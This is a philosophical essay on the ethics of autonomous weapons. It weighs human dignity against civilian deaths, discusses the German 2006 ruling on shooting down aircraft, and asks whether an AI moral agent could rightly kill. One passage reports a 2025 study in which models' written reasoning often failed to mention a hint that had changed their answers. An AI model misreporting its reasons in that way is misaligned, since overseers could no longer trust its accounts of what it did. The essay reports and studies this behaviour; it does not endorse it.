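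But states agreed easily partly because the agreement committed them to so little. Turkey could accept references to control and human judgement because it understood them to add nothing to existing law. The reply therefore shows that compliance is a better basis for consensus, but it does not show that compliance is a better basis for a strong treaty. Appealing to dignity would not have overcome the consensus rule either, because a state that wants no new restrictions can block a text whatever reason its supporters give.

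Campaigners can use different arguments for different purposes. Arguments about legal compliance can show what is wrong with current weapons, while arguments about dignity can explain why improving them might not be enough. Campaigners can also use the ICRC's arguments about misuse, which would still apply if the weapons became more accurate and don't require governments to agree on a moral theory. The difficulty is deciding what to emphasize, because the public may remember only the claim that the machines make mistakes.

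A treaty can also set a rule without giving the reasons for it. The ICRC's proposed ban would cover any autonomous weapon triggered by the presence of a person, however rarely it hit the wrong person. Such a ban wouldn't lapse when machines improved, but governments could still leave the treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to withdraw from the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, citing the threat from Russia, although landmines had not become any better at distinguishing soldiers from civilians.

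## Whether dignity is an absolute limit or can be outweighed

A commander who accepts that a person ought to decide on every attack still needs to know what to do when human control would lead to more civilian deaths. Much of the writing on intrinsic reasons for human control leaves this question open. Skerker and colleagues, for example, take no position on whether objections like theirs outweigh the good that autonomous weapons might do. Suppose one of these objections is sound, and an army wrongs enemy soldiers when it kills them without a human decision. If a more accurate autonomous weapon would spare 2 civilians in every 100 strikes, that might still justify the wrong.

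### Three views of the reason's strength

Heyns defended the absolute view, rejecting full autonomy even if it would save very large numbers of lives. He compared full autonomy with torture and pointed out that human rights law limits mass surveillance even where it would expose terrorist plots.

The comparison with surveillance supports Heyns less than the comparison with torture does. He says only that respect for privacy rules out surveillance beyond some point. Short of that point, governments weigh privacy against safety, as when a judge allows the police to tap a suspect's phone. If killing by machine is like surveillance, saving enough lives might justify some of it.

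Heyns also argues that the right to life protects a dignified life, not mere biological survival, so saving more lives doesn't make up for a loss of dignity. But if a soldier shoots a farmer dead by mistake, the farmer loses his dignified life along with his biological one. Heyns thinks everyone's life would be worse in a world where machines may kill people. Even if he is right, it's hard to believe that living in such a world would be worse for the farmer than dying.

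Purves, Jenkins and Strawser object that machines can't act for the right reasons. They hold that this objection always counts but that stronger reasons can outweigh it. In their landmine example, the objection applies to a mine that could tell soldiers from civilians, because it would choose its victims without acting for the right reasons, but not to an ordinary mine, which doesn't choose. They accept that the more advanced mine would still be better in another respect, because it would spare civilians, and that an army would have to weigh this against their objection. They don't say how many lives the mine would have to spare to outweigh the objection.

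The legal philosopher Michael Moore proposed an intermediate view, which philosophers call threshold deontology, in a 1989 essay on torture. He thought some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, but become permissible, and perhaps obligatory, once the good is great enough, especially if it consists of preventing something horrible. On this view, an official may not torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but might be allowed to do so to save a city.

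The legal scholar Larry Alexander objects that the threshold is arbitrary. In his reply, *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018, in a collection edited by Heidi Hurd), Moore describes the objection as a charge that thresholds are alien to deontology and that deontologists add them only to escape devastating counterexamples.

Part of this charge is easy to answer. Nobody can say why the threshold should be 1,000 lives and not 999, but some speeds are plainly too fast on a wet road even though nobody can say exactly where the limit lies. It is harder to explain why there should be a threshold at all. If 999 lives give an official no reason to torture, it is odd that adding one more should turn all 1,000 into a reason. Moore's defenders could say that the 999 lives were a reason too, but that the wrong of torture outweighed them. But then they hold the weighable view and give the wrong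 of torture a very large weight.

### The hijacked airliner

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small plane and circled over Frankfurt's banking district. He threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless the authorities let him make a phone call to the United States. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed after he got his call. With this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, Germany passed a law that took effect in 2005. It let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone evidently meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop them. Six people who often flew challenged the law.

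The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared void a law that allowed the military to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save others. The court held that the constitution didn't allow the federal government to use military weapons in such an emergency at home, and that the law violated human dignity. Under the German constitution, parliament may pass laws that limit the right to life, but dignity is inviolable, and the court has long held that the state must not treat a person as a mere object. The court reasoned that a state that shoots down the helpless passengers and crew kills them as a means of saving others and denies them the value that every human being has.

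The court also rejected several arguments for the law. It called the idea that passengers consent to this by boarding an "entirely preposterous fiction". It denied that they matter less because they will probably die anyway, since a person's dignity doesn't depend on how long they have left to live. The state must protect people on the ground, but only by means the constitution permits. A pilots' association had also told the court that a fighter crew could see little of what was happening on board, so the minister might have to act on a guess.

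Later that year, the public lawyer Oliver Lepsius, in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, praised the court's reasoning about federal powers but pointed out that it could have stopped there. The dignity clause leaves no room for balancing, so once the court applies it, parliament can hardly regulate the matter. He therefore thought the court should use the clause only as a last resort. He was also astonished that the court said so little about the duty to protect people on the ground, because he couldn't imagine a better case for that duty. In his view, the court had in a way denied parliament the right to make tragic choices.

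Heyns cites the ruling to support his position, and the Federal Constitutional Court did refuse to let the number of lives saved justify violating dignity. But it also held that dignity doesn't prevent the state from shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board. They chose to attack and could turn back at any time, so making them bear the consequences treats them as responsible people rather than as objects.

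An enemy soldier is more like the hijackers than the passengers, since he belongs to a force that is attacking or may attack. But unlike the hijackers, a conscript asleep in his barracks may never have chosen to fight, and he can't turn back to avert a strike he doesn't know is coming. The court's ruling doesn't settle the soldier's case, because it concerned the use of the armed forces outside a state of war.

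The law is also an awkward example for Heyns because it already required a human decision. Only the defence minister, or a cabinet colleague standing in for him, could give the order, and he had to consider the particular aircraft. The court still found a violation of dignity, so it objected to killing these people at all, whoever made the decision. Heyns replies that the law was wrong partly because parliament decided in advance that a category of people may be killed. But the laws of war also permit killing enemy soldiers as a category, and the German law, unlike a mandatory death penalty, left the minister free to refuse.

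The court's answer to the claim that the passengers would die anyway is more useful to Heyns. It suggests that the state can wrong a person who is about to die in any case. If so, the fact that the same combatants die in the test case whether the army sends soldiers or the machine is not enough to show that the machine doesn't wrong them. But the ruling doesn't show that using a machine to kill a lawful target wrongs him.

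### Fifty combatants and one civilian

In the test case, using soldiers for 1,000 strikes costs 20 civilian lives (30 wrongful deaths against the machine's 10). If each strike also kills one combatant, 1,000 combatants die by a human decision in return. For someone who weighs the two, refusing the machine makes sense only if each combatant's claim to a human decision is worth at least

20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.02

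of a civilian life. The 10 civilians whom the machine kills also die without a human decision, but counting their claims too barely changes the figure, since 20 ÷ 1,010 is about 0.0198.

A value of 0.02 means that 50 combatants' claims are together worth one civilian's life, so refusing the machine may sacrifice more than the low figure suggests. A commander who refused it would have to be willing to tell a dead woman's family that she had accepted their relative's death so that a person, rather than a machine, would decide to kill 50 enemy soldiers.

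The next table varies the gap while keeping the machine's total at 10. For illustration, it assumes that each claim is worth 0.03 of a civilian life on the weighable view, and that on the threshold view the constraint stops applying once human control results in 100 extra civilian deaths over the 1,000 strikes.

| Civilians soldiers wrongly kill | Extra deaths under human control | Value each claim must have to justify them | Absolute view | Weighable view | Threshold view |
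|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0.002 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 30 | 20 | 0.02 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 60 | 50 | 0.05 | Refuse | Use | Refuse |
| 160 | 150 | 0.15 | Refuse | Use | Use |

On these assumptions, all three views rule out using the machine in the test case, where soldiers kill 30. But someone who valued each claim at 0.01 would use it, and nobody has a reliable way to decide between 0.01 and 0.03. The weighable view has clear implications at the extremes. If soldiers and machines made equally few mistakes, it would require soldiers, so an army that had switched to machines would have to switch back if better training brought soldiers up to the machine's standard.

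Someone who holds the absolute view would reject the calculation. A person who refuses to torture a prisoner to save five lives hasn't valued freedom from torture at five lives, because she doesn't think saving lives could ever justify torture. For her, 0.02 only describes the consequences of her refusal. Still, her reason doesn't change how many civilians die, which is 150 in the last row of the table.

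The calculation also assumes that smaller claims add up, but sometimes they don't seem to. It would be wrong to let one person die to cure any number of headaches. If a combatant's claim to a human decision were as slight as a claim to have a headache cured, 1,000 such claims wouldn't outweigh one civilian's life, and the army should use the machine however small its advantage. A supporter of human control who relies on adding up these claims therefore has to show that each is serious enough to count.

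The threshold view also has a difficulty. In cases like Moore's, officials wrong one person, or a few, to avert a catastrophe. Here, the machine kills 50 combatants without a human decision for every civilian it spares, and a longer war doesn't change that ratio. Over 100,000 strikes, the machine would spare 2,000 civilians, which may sound like averting a catastrophe, but it would kill 100,000 combatants without a human decision.

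If being killed by a machine were as bad as being tortured, no plausible threshold would allow an army to kill 50 people that way to save one. If it is much less bad, it's unclear why the objection needs a threshold at all, since the harm could simply be weighed against other considerations.

Counting only the civilians saved, and not the combatants the army wrongs, creates a different problem, because whether a strike is permitted then depends on how many strikes are considered together. The machine spares an average of 0.02 civilians per strike, so a captain who considers one strike at a time would never reach a threshold of 1,000 lives and would have to refuse each one. A general who considers 100,000 of the same strikes at once would expect to spare 2,000 civilians and could approve them all.

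### The civilians' counterclaim

The civilians have dignity too, and a right not to be killed by mistake if the army can avoid it. Heyns denies that the choice is simply between civilians' lives and combatants' dignity. He says autonomous weapons also threaten civilians because they will still make errors, and perhaps nobody will be accountable for them. But the machine's errors are already counted in its 10 wrongful deaths. Accountability matters, but it would be strange to tell civilians that the army had chosen the more dangerous option so that somebody could answer for their deaths.

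Defenders of human control can reply that failing to save someone is different from wronging someone by killing them. A surgeon who refuses to take a kidney from an unwilling donor doesn't wrong the patient who dies without it, because the patient had no right to that kidney. Civilians may likewise have a right to be protected only by permissible means. If killing combatants by machine is impermissible, an army that refuses to do it doesn't wrong the civilians it fails to save as a result. The German court reasoned similarly about the people on the ground.

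This reasoning fits the airliner case, because hijackers would kill the people on the ground and the state would only fail to stop them. In the test case, the army's own soldiers kill the 30 civilians. An army that turns down the machine is choosing a way of fighting that it knows will kill more civilians. Similarly, a surgeon who chose a scalpel that slipped three times as often as another within her reach couldn't say that she had merely failed to prevent the injuries.

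Defenders might appeal to intention instead, but this doesn't clearly favour either the commander who sends soldiers or the one who sends the machine. They could argue that the soldiers don't intend to kill civilians, whereas the commander who sends the machine deliberately deprives people of a human decision. But she needn't intend that. She wants the machine's accuracy, and would gladly have a human decision as well if she could. She foresees the missing decision as a side effect, just as a commander who sends soldiers foresees that some will shoot civilians by mistake. Both commanders intend to kill the combatants, so that intention doesn't distinguish them.

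Defenders of human control have a better argument from the law of war. If the rule of proportionality lets armies accept some civilian deaths to win, perhaps they may also accept some to fight decently. But military advantage can shorten a war and so protect other people, including civilians. Human control in the test case brings no such benefit, because the military gain is the same with or without it.

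None of this disproves the absolute view, but its defenders must show that a combatant's claim to a human decision is so strong that a state must respect it even if that means killing more civilians itself. Heyns's comparison with torture doesn't establish this, because torture inflicts a terrible harm that the prisoner would otherwise escape, whereas a soldier would kill the combatant anyway. The machine changes only how the decision to kill him is made. That difference may matter, as the ruling on the airliner suggests, but it is hard to see why it should matter as much as torture does. The view that dignity can be outweighed is easier to defend because it requires only that the difference matter to some extent.

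### Asking the civilians

Civilians suffer the harm that results from human control, so an army might ask them whether they would prefer to face autonomous weapons or human soldiers. Sparrow imagines a foreign army asking this of people in Sudan while it fights on the land where they live. They may have done nothing to cause the war. Their country may be the victim of an unjust attack, or they may have protested against a government that gave the other side a just cause. The soldiers they would otherwise face are heavily armed 19-year-olds who may be badly trained, racist or both, so choosing the weapons may be rational. But Sparrow regards the consent as coerced, because the army asking for it is also the threat they are trying to escape.

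Coerced consent can't justify the attack, but the civilians' preference may still matter. Suppose a robber asks his victim whether she would rather lose her watch or her wallet. He has no right to either. But if she begs to keep the wallet because it holds the only photograph of her dead son, and he takes it anyway, he wrongs her more than he would have by taking the watch. Similarly, an army that is going to attack anyway has a reason to attack in the way the people in danger prefer, even if it has no right to attack.

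The charge of coercion is also weaker when the army didn't create the danger. If foreign troops arrive to stop a militia from massacring a village, the villagers may have only bad options, but the troops didn't cause that. Surgeons likewise act on a patient's choice between two risky operations, even though both of her options are bad.

The army would have to ask the villagers rather than assume they agree. The Federal Constitutional Court refused to infer passengers' consent from their boarding a plane, and a commander has no better grounds for inferring the villagers' consent because the machine makes fewer mistakes.

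Even if the villagers' consent were free and informed, it would cover only their own claims. It would answer the argument for imposing human control on them for the sake of their own dignity, but they can't give up a claim that belongs to the enemy soldier. If dignity is an absolute limit, their preference therefore makes no difference. If dignity can be outweighed, their preference strengthens the case for the machine, because the people it might kill by mistake would have accepted that risk to avoid a greater one.

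## Whether an AI that is a moral agent could rightly kill

Most intrinsic arguments for human control are based on the claim that a machine lacks something a soldier has, such as reasons of its own or an understanding of what a life is worth. An AI that was a moral agent would have these things. A moral agent is a being, human or not, that can understand moral reasons, act on them and bear responsibility.

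Some defenders of intrinsic arguments for human control accept that their arguments might not apply to an AI that was a moral agent. Skerker and colleagues say that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked by agents who can reason about morality, whether or not those agents are human. Sparrow concedes that a robot with full moral agency would change his argument about respect. An essay in The Strategy Bridge suggests that if it is wrong to treat people as mere means, it also seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them. This reasoning would not apply to an AI that was a moral agent, because such an AI would not be a mere means.

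### Having reasons

The argument about acting for the right reasons depends on the premise that a machine has no beliefs or desires. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that a being could have both without being conscious. For example, someone who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, but the belief doesn't feel like anything. A lecturer can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling a craving for it. If beliefs and desires are just states that guide behaviour in the right way, an AI could have them without a biological brain or consciousness.

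The people in these examples are conscious, however. The philosopher John Searle held that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious, and the lecturer can easily become aware of wanting the marker. But Searle's view is awkward too, because it implies that a machine incapable of consciousness would believe nothing, even if it planned ahead, corrected its mistakes and explained its plans.

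In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks argues that moral judgement requires more than beliefs and desires. He thinks that people who make a moral judgement step back from their own motives and ask whether it would be right to act on them. Engineers often train AI by reinforcement learning, which teaches it to choose actions that get a high score. An agent that only maximises its score can work out which attack would score highest, but it can't ask whether it ought to be seeking the score.

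The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that start out unsure what people want and learn it by watching them. Sparks finds this promising but insufficient. Such a machine could become certain of what people wanted and would then have nothing left to question, even if they wanted something terrible.

Sparks's objection applies to a machine that keeps maximising a fixed score when in use. Training with a score may not produce such a machine, just as a child praised for honesty doesn't always become an adult who is honest only for the praise. Sparks sees no reason to think that machines with the necessary distance from their motives are impossible.

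### Knowing what a life is worth

Skerker and colleagues set a harder condition, that an agent must have projects of its own and a sense of its mortality. A person's projects matter to her because she chose them over others, worked at them and suffered when they failed. She can then realise that other people's lives matter as much to them. Teenagers, who often feel invincible, tend to be reckless because they haven't yet fully learned this. A machine could keep a complete record of its actions without any sense that they made up its life. Skerker and colleagues rank such a machine below a sociopath in this respect, because a sociopath values his own life.

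They can't conceive of a machine that meets this condition, but the condition as stated doesn't require a biological body. An AI would need projects that it cared about and could fail at. It is less clear that it would need to be mortal, since having something to lose may be enough. Engineers might be able to restore it from a copy, so it might have little reason to fear destruction. But many soldiers believe in life after death and still understand what killing takes from someone.

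Caring about a project may require consciousness, though, and philosophers disagree about whether moral agency does. As Semler reports the debate, Kenneth Himma holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" because she thinks that without feelings they have no autonomy and can't respond to reasons. She thinks an agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though it need not have felt every kind of pain.

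Semler replies that people often understand the moral importance of experiences they have never had. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one. People also know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they can't imagine what its suffering is like. Feeling doesn't seem to produce the understanding either, because someone who has been sad can't understand depression just by thinking about her own sadness.

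These examples show that someone can understand without having had the same experience as the person affected, but not that a being with no experiences at all could. A person who has never been a refugee has still known fear and loss. Sadness is a limited guide to depression, but that shows only that having some experience isn't enough. Semler grants that her claim is partly speculative, and asks her opponents to explain what a small amount of feeling would add.

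Elisa Aaltola infers that moral agency requires shared feeling from the case of psychopaths, who are often good at working out what others feel but don't share the feeling. Semler answers that psychopaths also have trouble governing their own conduct, which could explain their behaviour equally well. They may also be moral agents who behave badly. MacIntosh goes further than Semler, arguing that people and robots follow law and morality in such similar ways that robots lack no crucial feature of human morality. But following the same rules doesn't show that a robot cares about the people the rules protect.

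Even if Semler is right, people might have a reason to reserve some decisions for conscious agents. She says only that this needs an argument. Haiden's version of Heyns's objection, that non-conscious agents should not kill conscious beings, is one such argument. It would rule out killing by a non-conscious moral agent but not by a conscious AI.

### Respect that goes both ways

Skerker and colleagues also require anyone with permission to kill to have morally significant interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for them in ways that matter. They add this requirement because the agreement between combatants is reciprocal. A landlord accepts a duty to respect her neighbour's building partly because she expects him to respect hers. Similarly, a missile officer feels the seriousness of an attack partly because an enemy could attack him and his fellow citizens.

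Semler's unfeeling agent may have no such interests. She notes that if only conscious beings can have a moral claim on others, an agent could have duties without being owed anything. Such an AI might be able to show an enemy soldier the respect Nagel requires, but the enemy could do nothing to it that mattered. Nagel's principle might therefore permit it to kill where the agreement between soldiers would not.

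### Answering for a death

A robot with full moral agency could answer for its own war crimes, so the worry about blame in Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) would not apply to it. Whether a robot would have to be conscious to be responsible depends on what responsibility is. Semler imagines an unfeeling being that harms someone, then explains why this was wrong and offers compensation, and she sees no reason to excuse it. She accepts that philosophers who base responsibility on emotions will disagree. Punishing an AI would also be difficult, since locking up one that didn't mind confinement would hardly punish it.

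Pope Leo XIV rejects the idea that a machine could be held responsible for anything. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), an address to AI scientists and other experts on 30 October, he called machines tools, not persons, and warned that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. People who suffer harm would have "to confront a faceless entity", in the English text quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*.

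This warning is about law, and it applies whether or not AI can be a moral agent. Companies are legal persons, and courts can fine them without deciding whether they understand anything. If a state made an autonomous weapon a legal person, a farmer whose daughter died in a mistaken strike might have to sue the weapon. The weapon would probably own nothing, and the officer who launched it and the company that built it might escape blame. Legislators could avoid this by keeping the officer and the company liable too, much as prosecutors can charge a company's directors along with the company. But governments and manufacturers would have an interest in a weaker law.

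Real moral agency wouldn't excuse the commander either. Human soldiers are moral agents, and courts still convict commanders who order them to commit crimes.

The Pope's deeper objection is that AI lacks what a person has. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) wrote that AI systems have no body, experiences or moral conscience, and feel neither joy nor pain. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) had already said that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, whereas AI's is defined by the tasks it performs. On this view, making an AI better at moral tasks would not make it a person. In October, Leo XIV said that decisions about life, freedom and force must always remain under human control, and made no exception for future AI.

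### Holding public office

Moral agency alone wouldn't give an AI a state's authority to kill. A tourist is a moral agent, but she can't sentence a burglar or order an air strike in the country she is visiting. An AI would have to be appointed to an office with limited powers, and someone would have to be able to dismiss it.

An AI might not need to be a member of the political community. Britain recruits Gurkhas from Nepal, and France has its Foreign Legion. Few people think these soldiers lack authority because many of them are not citizens. It seems to be enough that they are appointed and subject to military law. An AI that carried out a commander's decision to attack could perhaps hold a similar position.

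Membership matters more for those who decide whether the state goes to war and what it fights for. Citizens have some reason to trust an official who lives under the same laws and would also be harmed by a defeat. An AI might not be harmed at all. But making it a citizen would cause new problems. Even if it had interests of its own, which MacIntosh thinks a voter needs, there might be a million copies of it, and if each had a vote, the company that trained them could decide an election.

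### What present systems can do

Experiments can help determine whether any current AI understands moral reasons. Semler borrows a list of relevant abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Suppose a soldier understands that a man's surrender makes it wrong to shoot him. She can follow someone else's explanation of this and give one in her own words. She can conclude from his surrender that shooting him would be wrong, and if she knows only that it would be wrong, she can find the reason. She can also make both inferences in a similar case, such as when a man is unconscious and can't surrender.

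The 2025 experiments on models' moral advice tested these abilities only indirectly. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice highly, which suggests that it could explain a verdict persuasively, but not that it could apply the same reason to a new case. Most models leaned towards answering "no", which is evidence against their having these abilities, because someone who understands why an act is wrong should reach the same verdict however the question is worded.

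Another test is whether a model's explanation matches what influenced it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time, and that of DeepSeek's R1 39%. An agent that doesn't report why it acted would struggle to answer for a killing. But the models weren't deciding whether to kill, and people also misreport their reasons.

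These models are all old now, and newer ones may do better. Semler wrote in 2025 that some AI systems already used moral concepts accurately, but that nothing yet had moral understanding without consciousness. This was her judgement, not a test result. Better test results alone would not satisfy Skerker and colleagues. They grant that a future machine might act exactly as a responsible agent would, but they deny that it could understand the gravity of killing.

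### A soldier and not a weapon

In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) distinguishes a machine that acts autonomously, without supervision but within its programming, from an AI that has autonomy. An AI with autonomy could reflect on its instructions and reject them. Bellaby thinks such an AI would be too unpredictable to use as a weapon, and that guaranteeing its agreement would limit its autonomy.

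An AI that is a moral agent could refuse orders, which would make it a poor weapon. But armies already rely on people who can disagree with their orders, and anyone who values soldiers' ability to refuse has a reason to welcome it in an AI. The AI would have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, and it might also have a claim not to fight in a war it considered unjust. However, if 1,000 soldiers are ordered to fire on a crowd, some may refuse while others obey, whereas 1,000 copies of one AI would probably all refuse or all fire.

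Engineers might also train an AI to want to fight, so that it never refused. Its willingness wouldn't show that it had volunteered. If parents raised a boy to want only a soldier's life, people would doubt that he chose freely when he enlisted at 18, and engineers could influence an AI far more than parents influence a child. If the AI's willingness doesn't count as consent, sending it to fight might wrong it. It would then resemble a conscript, and Skerker and colleagues have not yet extended their agreement to conscripts.

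An army would also have to count the AIs it loses. Suppose that over 1,000 strikes, human soldiers wrongly kill 30 civilians and lose 15 of their own, while AI agents wrongly kill 10 civilians and lose 40 of theirs. If losing an AI is as bad as the death of a person, the AI force has the higher total, 50 against 45, even though it wrongly kills fewer civilians. The loss might be much smaller if the AI survived in a copy when its vehicle was destroyed.

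On Skerker and colleagues' account, an AI could have permission to kill only if it had interests of its own, because without them it couldn't take part in the agreement between soldiers. An army could violate those interests by sending the AI to fight. An army might prefer Semler's unfeeling agent, which could refuse unlawful orders and which it might not wrong by sending into danger, but that agent has no interests and so couldn't have permission to kill on this account.

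### Telling agency from imitation

An AI's statements about itself are weak evidence of whether it has feelings, because it has learned from what people have written. It could describe grief or the fear of death movingly whether or not it felt either. A denial would prove little if its developers had trained it to deny having feelings.

Semler's account offers more to test, since it requires an agent to decide differently when the reasons are different. Testers could show an AI an armed man in a street and change one fact at a time, for example by having him drop his rifle or pick up a child. They could then check whether the fact the AI gave as its reason was the one that changed its decision. Consistent success would be good evidence that the AI responds to moral reasons, but it wouldn't show that anything matters to the AI. Researchers can look inside it for features associated with consciousness,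 but theories of consciousness differ on which features count.

The army may also not judge honestly whether its AI is a moral agent. It could gain by calling the AI an agent after a wrongful killing and a tool when sending it to near-certain destruction.

For someone who thinks dignity can be outweighed, the probability of moral agency affects whether to use the AI. Suppose she values a combatant's claim at 0.03 of a civilian life and thinks that a decision by any moral agent would satisfy it. Let p be the probability that the AI is a moral agent, and w the wrong of sending such an agent to fight, per strike and in the same units. If the AI is as accurate as the machine in the test case, it spares 0.02 civilians per strike, so she should use it only when

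(1 − p) × 0.03 + p × w < 0.02.

If sending the AI wrongs nobody, w is 0 and p must be greater than one in three. If w is 0.02 or more, no value of p is high enough. Growing confidence that an AI is a moral agent therefore isn't enough to justify sending it, because the army must also consider the AI's own claims.

Nobody has a reliable way to estimate p or w, but an army can choose an arrangement that depends less on them. Under Asaro's proposal to use the AI as an adviser, an officer decides on each attack and remains responsible, and she fires only if the AI also approves. If the AI is just a tool, its veto prevents some mistakes, and if it is a moral agent, the veto lets it refuse to take part in a killing. An AI that is a moral agent would still have no way to leave the army, so developers have a reason not to give military AI lasting projects of its own or other features that make it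 more likely to have interests.
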